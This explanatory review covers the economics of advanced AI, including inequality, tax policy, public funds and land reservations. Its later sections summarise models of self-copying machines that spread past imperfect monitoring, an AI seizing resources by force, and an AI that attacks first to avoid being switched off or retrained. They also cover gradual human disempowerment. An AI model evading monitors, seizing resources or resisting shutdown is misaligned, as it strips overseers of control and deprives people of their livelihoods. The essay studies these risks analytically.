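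Once machines can do all the work, an extra machine no longer needs a human worker to be productive. The return on machines therefore need not fall much as their number grows, and owners who save more than others can keep growing richer relative to them.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. But Trammell and Patel expect company shares to gain the most from automation, and the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares while the poorer half own 1%. The Gini coefficient for income could therefore exceed 0.9. The highest income figure ever recorded for a country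 is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would stabilise at that level if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. But returns might differ, for example because some investments are open only to large investors. Private companies, whose shares the public can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to technology that outsiders find hard to value. If investigating such companies costs $1 million a year and raises an investor's return by two percentage points, it is worthwhile only for someone with more than $50 million. AI could narrow the gap in returns by making the investigation cheaper or helping small savers pool their money.

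Attitudes to risk could also matter. Suppose investors can put money each year into a project that has an even chance of tripling it or losing it all. Someone who invests a quarter of their wealth each time will typically get about 6% richer each year. Someone who invests half will typically get no richer, and someone who invests everything will soon be ruined. The Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to invest for the fastest long-run growth, here a quarter. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, nearly all wealth will eventually belong to people who roughly follow this rule.

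Whole countries could also end up with little. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, because they could import machines and techniques that made their workers much more productive. Under full automation, incomes would instead stay roughly in proportion to each country's initial capital per person. Natural resources would help a country only a little as long as they earned such a small share of world income, and some belong to foreigners, who own about half of South Africa's.

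People who expect all this might start saving now. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households whose share of AI labour depends on their wealth when AI is invented. They save more beforehand to get a larger share, and interest rates rise. But if every household increased its wealth by the same proportion, none would get a larger share.

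### Will capital really take everything?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot, but points out that it might stop at 60% or 70% rather than reach 100%. Unless machines can replace workers perfectly, capital takes all income only if it keeps growing without limit, so the return must always be high enough to persuade people to save more. Land or some other scarce input could lower that return.

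Rapid progress creates another obstacle because it makes machines lose value faster, and their earnings must cover that loss, as in Hanson's model. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips depreciate by 30% a year, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general. An investor who wants to earn 4% after depreciation would therefore need a chip to bring in 34% of its price each year.

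Albrecht's argument is more reassuring for people who live on wages than for people who live on what they own, since labour would keep a lasting share of income if capital stopped growing. If the return after depreciation in the saving example were 4% instead of 20%, humans who spent 5% of their wealth each year would become 1% poorer each year, while the AI owners would still become 3% richer. After 50 years the human share would again be 12%, but human wealth would have fallen by 39%.

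Labour wouldn't necessarily become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it, although Albrecht says it would. In Trammell's example where output is M + L, machines replace humans perfectly and the wage doesn't change, but labour's share of output becomes tiny.

Some critics don't think inequality would matter much. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi asks why anyone should mind that one person has a million dollars and a nice apartment while another owns the Andromeda galaxy. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where others owned galaxies. This is reasonable if the poorer person's living standard is secure, but he agrees that great wealth can turn into political power, which could threaten that living standard.

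### Rich humans, poor humans and AI owners

Much of the debate concerns inequality among humans. Trammell and Patel compare rich humans with poor ones, and Maresca's households and Albrecht's workers and savers are all human. In their models, humans would still own everything even if all income went to capital. Korinek and Stiglitz's long-run scenario instead concerns inequality between humans and independent AI entities.

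Zvi criticises Trammell and Patel for tacitly assuming that humans will keep the capital. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would earn the best returns and end up with all of it. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit also expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. He argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, that ordinary investors can't just buy a small piece of everything, and that AI systems will know better which pieces to buy.

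But humans could hire AI advisers. If these were as good as the advisers AI owners used, AI owners would lose their advantage in knowledge. Rules that kept small investors out of private companies could also keep out many digital minds. Any small gap in returns that remained would take a long time to matter. If both groups saved equally but humans earned one percentage point less a year, humans would still have 38% of all wealth after 50 years.

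The two kinds of inequality can also affect each other. Suppose AI owners start with 50% of all wealth, a frugal human minority with 10% and other humans with 40%. The AI owners and the frugal minority spend 1% of their wealth each year, and the other humans spend 5%. After 50 years, humans have 24% of all wealth, and the minority owns about two-thirds of that. In the long run the human share levels off at about 17%, and almost all of it belongs to the minority. A few frugal humans could therefore preserve a human share of wealth without most people benefiting from it.

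So it matters whom a policy would help. A tax that moves wealth from rich humans to poor ones doesn't raise humans' total share, and a rule that keeps land human-owned doesn't help humans who have no land.

### Forbidding humans to sell their land

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that it may be necessary to limit humans' ability to sell land and other resources in fixed supply to AI entities, so that humans aren't priced out. If humans couldn't transfer the resources they already own, they could keep using them however high the price rose. Korinek and Stiglitz call this a human "reservation". For energy, which people use up, the equivalent would be a permanent right to a certain amount each year.

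Without a ban, Korinek and Stiglitz expect humans to be tempted to sell their land because they may be less patient than AI entities, and because an AI entity that can earn more from the land will outbid human buyers. Suppose a solar company offers a family $1 million for a plot that grows $5,000 worth of food a year. At a 20% return, the money would earn $200,000 a year, so selling looks sensible. If the family spends 15% of its wealth each year and reinvests the rest, its budget grows by 5% a year. But if food prices rise by 15% a year, buying the food it used to grow takes up its entire budget after 34 years.

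A reservation secures a quantity of resources rather than a share of wealth, so it could be enough for humans to live on even if AI owners had nearly everything else. But it also gives up the output that machines could have produced there. If land had a weight of 5% in production, as in the earlier Cobb–Douglas examples, withholding half of it would reduce output by only about 3%. With a weight of 50%, output would fall by 29%. The reservation would therefore reduce output more as land became scarcer, which is also when humans would need it most.

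People would look for ways around the ban. A family that couldn't sell its land might lease it for 99 years and collect all the rent in advance, or borrow against it and default. The law would have to forbid those transactions too, though it could safely allow short leases, which would let humans collect some of the rising rent. Voters might also repeal the ban, since any generation could make a lot of money by selling land that later generations would need.

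The ban would not help people who own no land, so it would have to begin with a redistribution or include a shared reserve. A growing population would also have less land per person. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that the idea depends on superintelligent AI entities respecting property rights.

### An income that follows resource prices

Korinek and Stiglitz's alternative is to give humans an income that rises regularly with the prices of scarce factors such as land. People could then move house, or buy less land and more of something else, and machines could use any land where they were more productive.

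Ordinary inflation adjustments might not protect people near subsistence. Suppose housing and energy triple in price while other goods fall by half. If the average household spends 20% of its budget on housing and energy, its cost of living doesn't change, so an income linked to average prices doesn't rise. But a poor household that spends 60% of its budget on housing and energy needs twice as much money to buy the same things.

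This income could be affordable. If humans need 10% of all land and energy, a 10% tax on the income owners earn from those resources will always pay for it, because the revenue and the cost rise together. While that income is 5% of all income, the policy costs 0.5% of all income. If its share rose to 50%, the policy would cost 5%, but the tax rate would stay at 10%.

An indexed income protects what people can buy but doesn't make them owners, so they would have no land to fall back on if the government stopped paying. Delays in adjusting the payment could also be dangerous. If it were adjusted annually and prices rose 20% a year, it would buy about 17% less by the end of the year. If prices doubled each year, it would buy half as much. The total cost would grow with the number of recipients, so it would depend on whether digital minds had an equal claim, as in the earlier basic-income example.

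### Taxing consumption

Governments today rely heavily on taxing wages. The most they can raise this way falls with labour's share of output, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show. If labour's share is s, the maximum revenue as a fraction of output is

s/(1 + ε × s),

where ε measures how strongly people change their hours of work when their take-home pay changes. With ε = 0.5, the maximum is 49% of output when labour's share is 65%, but only 9.5% when it is 10%. Once labour's share fell below about 29%, no tax on wages could raise the 25% of output that American governments now collect from all taxes together.

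Korinek and Lockwood consider two stages. In the first, human labour loses much of its value but humans still do most of the consuming, and they recommend relying mainly on a consumption tax. A consumption tax at a constant rate does not reduce the reward for saving. With a 25% tax on purchases, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods now. If they invest the money for a year and earn 20%, they have $120 and can buy $96 worth, which is 20% more. A 25% tax on investment income would cut that gain to 15%.

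By one estimate, a consumption tax of roughly 37.5% could replace all American taxes. If wages disappeared, a very high rate combined with equal payments to everyone could in theory make consumption nearly equal without discouraging investment. In practice, people would evade the tax or switch to untaxed activities, such as making things at home. Some tax on capital income might then be worthwhile despite its effect on saving.

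Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, distinguish final services from productive investment. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription is a tax on consumption, but taxing the same chatbot when a bakery uses it to plan deliveries raises the cost of producing bread. They would therefore limit taxes on AI tokens and robot services to final customers during the first stage.

A consumption tax secures public revenue as long as wealthy owners eventually spend their money on themselves, but it raises little from owners who reinvest almost everything. The AI owners in the saving example spend only 1% of their wealth a year, so a tax that took half of that spending would raise 0.5% of their wealth a year. Trammell and Patel add that if a government can't commit to a steady rate, the rich may wait to spend until taxes are lower. Trammell and Patel also want to spread ownership,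 so that political power doesn't belong to a few.

### Taxing capital

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing the AI systems' capital to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of the problem, the best annual tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which humans discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%.

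Suppose AI systems own capital that grows by 20% a year before tax. An annual tax of 10% on that capital at first raises two and a half times as much as a 4% tax, but it slows growth to 10% a year instead of 16%. After about 15 years, the lower tax raises more each year, and after 50 years it raises eight times as much. If this revenue were paid to humans, they could live very well on it even if they owned no capital.

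In the saving example, a 4% tax would also stop the human share from falling. The AI owners' wealth would grow by 15% a year instead of 19%, as fast as human wealth, and humans could also spend the revenue. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the example shows that a modest tax could offset a persistent gap in saving.

The cost of taxing capital depends on when the tax begins. Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax discourages saving, and that this would do more harm than it does today if growth came from accumulating machines. They still think a progressive tax is worthwhile because it would limit inequality. Albrecht objects that as long as labour matters to production, lower investment leaves each worker with less equipment, so workers bear part of the cost. Korinek and Lockwood likewise think taxes on computing power and robots suit the second stage but not the first.

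Capital taxes could fail because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5% return, and in less than a year at a 100% return. Today's tax havens stay small partly because they have few workers, but under full automation a country could attract robot factories without a large population. If that country outgrew the rest of the world, other countries might no longer be able to force it to cooperate.

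Inheritance taxes may do less harm to saving, because people seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own. Around half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned. But these taxes raise nothing from owners who don't die. Zvi expects those owners to include AI systems and, if medicine can cure ageing, very rich humans.

Trammell and Patel also consider requiring owners to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. In the saving example, making the AI owners spend 5% would keep the human share at 50%. Zvi objects that the owners might meet such a requirement by wasting enormous amounts of resources. They might also spend the money on land and energy, which would make both more expensive for humans.

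### Taxing land and other rents

Unlike most capital, land can't be moved abroad to escape a tax, and as Korinek noted, taxing it doesn't distort the economy. Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument to other rents, such as those from radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopolies. In practice, it is hard to separate the rent from the return on investment. A farm's price includes the value of its irrigation system, and an AI company's high profits may be a reward for taking a large risk.

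Trammell and Patel don't think land taxes can do much to limit inequality, because such taxes can't raise more than landowners earn. If natural resources receive 5% of income, a tax that takes all of it leaves the other 95% untouched. But the same tax could still raise far more than enough to give everyone a good living standard. If the economy grew a hundredfold and resources still received 5% of income, the tax would raise five times today's entire output.

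This would fail if landowners were powerful enough to block the tax. It would also fail if humans still owned most of the land and had nobody else to tax, because the tax would then redistribute income among humans without adding to it.

### Owning machines in common

A government could also set up a sovereign wealth fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays citizens from the profits. Korinek and Lockwood list such funds among measures to take before AI displaces most labour. They also list windfall clauses, which are companies' voluntary promises to share exceptional profits, and "Universal Basic Capital", which would give people their own stakes in AI companies. These measures could spread the gains from AI without discouraging investment, which a tax on ordinary returns would do. If AI were less profitable than expected, humans would still have their wages.

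A public fund gives people without savings a claim on the machines, and it may be large enough to invest in private companies that small savers can't invest in. But the government has to find the money to buy the shares, and could lose some of that money by choosing the wrong companies. A windfall clause costs the public nothing, but a company might never earn enough to trigger it or might break its promise.

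A fund's share of all capital also shrinks if it earns the same return as other owners but spends a larger fraction of its wealth. Suppose a fund owns 10% of all capital, earns 20% a year and pays out 4% of its wealth annually, while private owners earn the same return and spend only 1%. After 50 years, its annual payments are almost 3,000 times as large as at the start, but it owns only 2.4% of all capital. To keep its 10% share, it would have to limit payments to 1% of its wealth. If people hold individual stakes instead, they can also sell or spend them. Trammell and Patel suggest that a maximum spending rate might be needed to stop people from using up the assets that they and their descendants will live on. This limit would have much the same purpose as the ban on selling land.

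At the extreme, the state could own all capital. Trammell and Patel consider this the logical choice for anyone who cares only about efficiency and equal incomes, because larger investors can earn higher returns. They argue that it wouldn't require central planning, since AI entrepreneurs could compete with one another using state-owned capital, and citizens could decide how to spend their equal incomes. Zvi replies that whoever directs the machines would still decide what the machines worked towards. Citizens would also have no property of their own to live on if the people or AI systems running the government decided to stop paying them.

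## What if AI systems act for themselves or ignore property rights?

Taxes, public funds and reserved land all depend on owners controlling their machines and on courts being able to enforce property rights. If either condition failed, humans could lose resources even if the machines didn't rebel. In one economic model, humans end up with nothing to consume even though they own everything and nobody breaks the law.

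### How a machine that favours copying can spread

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which firms combine machines with a fixed supply of electricity. Humans own the firms and the electricity. Each machine lasts for one round of production, in which it makes both new machines and goods for humans. Its software decides the split and copies itself onto every new machine. Owners choose how much electricity a machine gets, but they can't rewrite its software.

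Ely and Szentes use a general production function. As an example, suppose that H machines sharing E units of electricity produce

Y = 4 × H × E/(H + E),

and that there are 100 units of electricity.

| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Goods for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Humans do best with 100 machines, each of which makes one replacement and one unit of goods. But a copying error could produce a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself and 0.9 units of goods. If machines, goods and electricity all cost 1 per unit, the owner of either version sells 2 units of output and pays 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity, so the owner has no financial reason to prefer the original. The original only replaces itself, while the new version multiplies by 1.1 each round, so one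 machine of the new version becomes about 11 after 25 rounds.

The copier doesn't want anything and harms nobody directly. As its descendants multiply, each machine gets less electricity and humans get fewer goods. This can continue until 300 machines use all the electricity to replace themselves. In earlier examples, the owners of a fixed factor became rich as machines multiplied. Here the price of electricity falls to zero, because electricity only helps to make machines that nobody can use to produce anything else.

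### How much buyers need to know

If buyers can identify each machine's software, they can pay less for copiers. If the price of a copier were zero, its owner could sell only the 0.9 units of goods, which wouldn't cover the electricity bill of 1. The owner would do better to unplug it, which would stop it from making copies.

Transparency stops copiers from spreading only if prices reflect the differences between machines. Ely and Szentes find that the efficient outcome is also possible when every machine has the same price, but copiers could then invade even though everyone could recognise them. If buyers can't tell machines apart, copiers get as much electricity as other machines, and the only stable outcome is the one with no goods for humans.

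Ely and Szentes find that even very good monitoring works much less well than perfect transparency. Suppose buyers see how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so a reading above 1.1 exposes a copier. To make things as hard as possible for copiers, assume that every machine made by an exposed copier is destroyed. If errors close to the limit are rare (the figures assume a triangular distribution), copiers grow as follows.

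| Extra copies per round | Chance of exposure per round | Growth factor per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

A machine that makes 5% too many copies dies out, but one that makes 1% too many spreads. Making the distortion ten times smaller cuts the machine's advantage tenfold but its risk of exposure a hundredfold, so however accurate the monitoring is, a small enough distortion still helps the machine spread. Ely and Szentes prove that with any imperfection of this kind, the only stable outcome is again the one in which humans consume nothing.

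Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, under which a competitive market leaves no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off. But the theorem about copiers doesn't establish how long the failure would take. In the example, the 1% copier needs about 1,400 rounds to multiply a thousandfold. If monitoring were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading copier would need about 138,000 rounds.

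Buyers in the model also see only one reading for each machine. If they could follow a family of machines over many generations, the errors would tend to average out and reveal a persistent 1% excess. A government that saw consumption falling could also order inspections. So the model is convincing evidence that competition alone may not remove small flaws in self-copying software, but much weaker evidence that human consumption would fall to zero.

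### When the stronger party takes what it wants

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models an economy without property rights. He adapts Piccione and Rubinstein's "jungle economy," in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. Taking uses up no resources, and weaker agents can't form alliances.

If an AI is stronger than every human and would benefit from even the last unit of resources after taking all the others, it takes everything. If there are 1,000 units and the AI has no use for more than 300, humans keep at least some of the other 700. How the units humans keep are divided among them depends on which humans are strongest.

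Gans uses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. At first the AI needs metal and has no use for wood. It can do research that lets it make paperclips from other materials, and it does so until one more unit spent on research makes only one more unit usable. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and spending θ units on research makes 20√θ units usable. The AI then spends 100 units on research and 100 on paperclips, and leaves the other 800 alone. If its research were three times as productive, it would use all 1,000.

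A limited goal might not protect humans either. Bostrom argued that an AI told to make a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had finished, so it might keep making more or use ever more resources to check its count.

The AI must also use resources to become strong enough to take things. Gans shows that it will take everything if the holdings of the next-strongest human are always worth more than the extra resources needed to overpower that person. Suppose humans own equal shares of the 1,000 units, and becoming stronger than a fraction y of humanity uses k × y² units. If k is 400, overpowering everyone uses 400 units and the AI keeps 600. If k is 1,000, the AI stops after overpowering the weaker half of humanity, because going further would use more than it gained. It takes 500 units and uses 250 of them to become stronger, while the stronger half loses nothing.

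Better defences could protect humans from an AI with unlimited wants by making theft unprofitable, though in this example they protect only the strong. The example leaves out alliances. Humans can pool their strength in states and armies, which makes the weak harder to rob, but AI systems could also form alliances, so it isn't clear which side including them would favour.

### Why an AI might not build a stronger one

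The paperclip AI might decide against becoming powerful. Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI whose goal is power. Such an AI would be stronger than its creator and would want the resources for itself. The paperclip AI would have the same problem controlling it that humans have controlling the paperclip AI, and would make no paperclips as a result. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the power-seeking AI switched off.

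It would still switch on AIs that only do research, because they couldn't take anything from it. They wouldn't create a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason.

One objection is that an AI might be better than humans at giving its successor the right goal. The AI could tell the successor to collect resources, hand them over and then stop. Gans replies that the successor could never be certain that its help was no longer needed. If the successor expected to be needed again, it would refuse to switch itself off and might keep gathering power.

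He accepts that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. This is a serious weakness, since an AI might gain power by writing better software for itself or running more copies with the same goal. The argument also doesn't rule out humans building a power-seeking AI, as a government might for its army.

Gans concludes that if AIs remain too weak to seize anything, they must get all their resources through voluntary trade, so humans can't be made worse off. But voluntary trade can hurt people who take no part in it, as in the earlier example of the solar company and the wheat field. Preventing AI systems from stealing would therefore protect what humans own, but it wouldn't protect them from lower wages or higher food prices.

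### Would much more capable agents trade with humans?

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trade does not always benefit both sides, contrary to what economists usually expect. The paper bases this conclusion on a model in which a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, which may be humans or AI systems. Each agent spends fixed fractions of its money on its own products and on those of others, choosing the fractions that give it the most utility per round in the long run.

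An agent that buys from others may end up with less money to spend. Suppose agent A gets 1 unit of utility from each dollar it spends on its own products and 1.8 from each dollar it spends on B's, while B spends all its money on A's products. If A buys only from itself, it eventually holds all the money. If it buys only from B, the two end up with half each. With one dollar in total, A gets 1 unit of utility per round in the first case and 0.9 in the second. A would gain by switching to B's products only if they gave it more than twice as much utility per dollar as its own.

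Cai and colleagues show that the two agents trade only if each at least doubles its utility per dollar by buying from the other. Even then, they may not trade, because an agent that expects to sell nothing has no reason to buy.

They then consider two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans, and assume that a dollar spent with either AI gives any buyer more utility than a dollar spent with either human. An AI never buys from the humans, because it could get more utility by buying from itself and would keep the money. Humans who bought from the AIs would gradually run out of money, since none of it would come back. So in equilibrium the two groups don't trade, and the humans get no benefit from the AIs. The abstract claims this only for "some equilibria", but the theorem covers every equilibrium of this four-agent economy.

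The result depends heavily on the assumption that a dollar always buys the same amount of utility from a given seller. Suppose an AI can cook a meal for $1 and a human cook charges $2, so the AI has no reason to buy. In an ordinary market, the cook would lower the price, and the AI would buy once a meal cost less than $1, but in the model the cook's price is fixed.

The model also has no separate goods in which humans could specialise. With such goods, a human and an AI can both gain from trade even if the AI is better at making everything. Suppose that in a day an AI can make 100 meals or 100 computer programs, and a human can make 10 meals or one program. If the human trades two meals for one of the AI's programs, the human gives up two meals instead of the ten they could have made in the time it takes them to write a program. The AI gets two meals in the time it would have taken to make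 one.

This is the argument from comparative advantage discussed earlier, and the model doesn't refute it. Cai and colleagues say they want to extend their work to different kinds of products and a growing supply of money. But the cook, like the doctor, may earn too little to live on. If trade stopped entirely, humans could go back to producing for one another, as in Restrepo's argument, provided they kept the land and energy they needed.

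### Rights that could make peace pay

Whether trade remains valuable also matters for peace, because a party that gains a lot from trade has more to lose by attacking. For this reason, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, so an AI wouldn't need to be conscious to receive them.

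Today an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system pursues goals of its own, the company has a strong incentive to reprogram it or switch it off, and the law will support the company. A capable AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with the following payoffs.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
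| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" includes switching the AI off or retraining it. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would have had if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

Promising not to attack wouldn't help, because if one side destroyed the other, there might be no court left to punish the attacker. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, because humans might withdraw it later and it benefits AI systems only at humans' expense. Threatening AI systems with punishment would have little effect while they expected to be shut down anyway.

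Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI could invent a vaccine in return for some computing power, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. Each exchange would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more would make peace increasingly valuable. An AI with property would also have something to lose if it broke the law.

Enough trade can make peace worth more than a surprise attack. Suppose peace also brings each side 100 units of gains from trade every year, and both discount the future at 4% a year. These gains are worth 2,500 today, so peace is worth 5,500, compared with 5,000 for a successful surprise attack. If trade brings only 20 units a year, peace is worth 3,500 and attacking is the better choice again. Even with the larger gains, the two sides still need some reason to trust each other, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking too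 and nothing otherwise.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of "moderate power". Humans can switch off weaker systems, and much stronger ones might not need or fear humans. The proposal would be least effective in the situation Cai and colleagues describe, where AI systems gain nothing from trading with humans. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable to AI systems long after they surpass us at every task. That is plausible, but as the last example shows, small gains from trade would not be enough, because seizing the land and energy humans use could be worth more to an AI than anything humans could sell it.

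Companies might also have less reason to build AI systems that could keep their own earnings. A podcast interview with Salib, AXRP's *44* (2025), discusses whether building such systems could be profitable. It could be if the AI first had to repay what it cost to build, but a company would earn more from a system it owned forever.

### What the rights would cost humans

Giving AI systems property rights might prevent a war, but it could also speed up the decline in humans' share of resources. In Korinek's model of competition for land, one condition that can keep the human population from falling towards zero is that machines have no property rights. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would remove this protection, and they expect AI systems to acquire computing power one unit at a time.

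The saving example from earlier gives a sense of how fast ownership could shift. Suppose AI systems begin with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 19% a year while human wealth grows by 15%. After 50 years they own about 5% of the total, and after about 134 years they own half. This leaves out what they earn by working, which could make the shift much faster if they did most of the world's work.

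Without the rights, those earnings would go to the companies that owned the AI systems. Human shareholders might benefit, but people without shares might get nothing, and companies that reinvested all their profits would still compete with them for land and energy.

Whether giving AI systems rights is worthwhile depends on whether we care more about humans' share of wealth or their standard of living. Suppose that without these rights, humans have a 20% chance of losing everything in a conflict, and otherwise own all wealth. With the rights, the chance is 10%, and humans otherwise own half. Their expected share is 80% without the rights and 45% with them. But the rights make humans more likely to survive, and half of a much larger economy could make them far richer than they are today. If the rights didn't reduce the risk of conflict, humans would give up half their wealth without becoming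 any safer.

A government could grant AI systems some rights and withhold others, for example by letting them buy computing power but not the land humans live on. This would preserve many of the gains from trade and reduce the danger to human living standards. Gans suggests that AI systems might obey even a complete ban on owning property without being forced to. Secure property rights would protect weak AI systems from stronger ones, so the weak systems might lose more than they gained by getting around the ban. This depends on his assumption that AI systems would choose to stay weak.

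### Losing influence without a seizure

Humans might also keep their legal rights but gradually lose the ability to use them effectively. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. People influence economies and governments through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also because economies and governments need their work. If machines did that work better, institutions would have less reason to serve human interests.

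In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies therefore have good reason to make what people want, and most people can afford to buy it because they earn wages. If AI did the work, wages could shrink, and companies could have less reason to make what people want. The shift could begin before AI was fully capable, because people would have less reason to train for jobs they expected it to take over. Taxes could also speed up the shift, because employers often pay social security contributions on human wages but nothing equivalent for AI.

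Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative case, humans are rich but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because firms stop serving them. For example, if a water system costs $10 million a year to run and its customers together can pay only $8 million, a private company will close it, even if every customer would pay a fair price for the water alone.

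Humans could lose influence even over how the money they still had was spent. Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI shopping assistant might misunderstand what its user wants. Prices would still reflect what people want if these mistakes were independent and cancelled out across millions of users, but if many assistants favoured the same marketplace, firms would respond to that bias rather than to what people want.

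Governments also depend on people, because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its revenue from something like oil and has less need of its citizens' consent. An automated police force would also make it easier to suppress protests. If such a government supported everyone with a basic income, citizens would become more dependent on a government that needed them less. Redistribution could therefore solve the problem of low wages but leave people more exposed to changes in government policy.

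The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government doesn't have to abandon its citizens when it gets a new source of income. But every oil state still needs humans to run its offices and army, so none of them shows what would happen if machines could do those jobs too.

Other institutions might hold governments and companies in check, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that a loss of human control in one institution can also spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying against limits on AI and on advertising that makes automation more popular. AI companions and AI-written news could shape what people want from their governments. A government that kept humans in charge of its economy or defence might fall behind a rival that didn't. Humans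 as a whole could lose control even if each decision to rely more on AI looked sensible to whoever made it and every system did exactly what its user asked.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. That assumption is questionable, because a slow decline would give people time to react. Workers whose wages were falling would still have votes for many years, and they could use them to slow automation or secure a share of its profits. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the same pressures would weaken such resistance. Their argument is strongest if growth keeps most people comfortable, because they might see no reason to object until they had little influence left.
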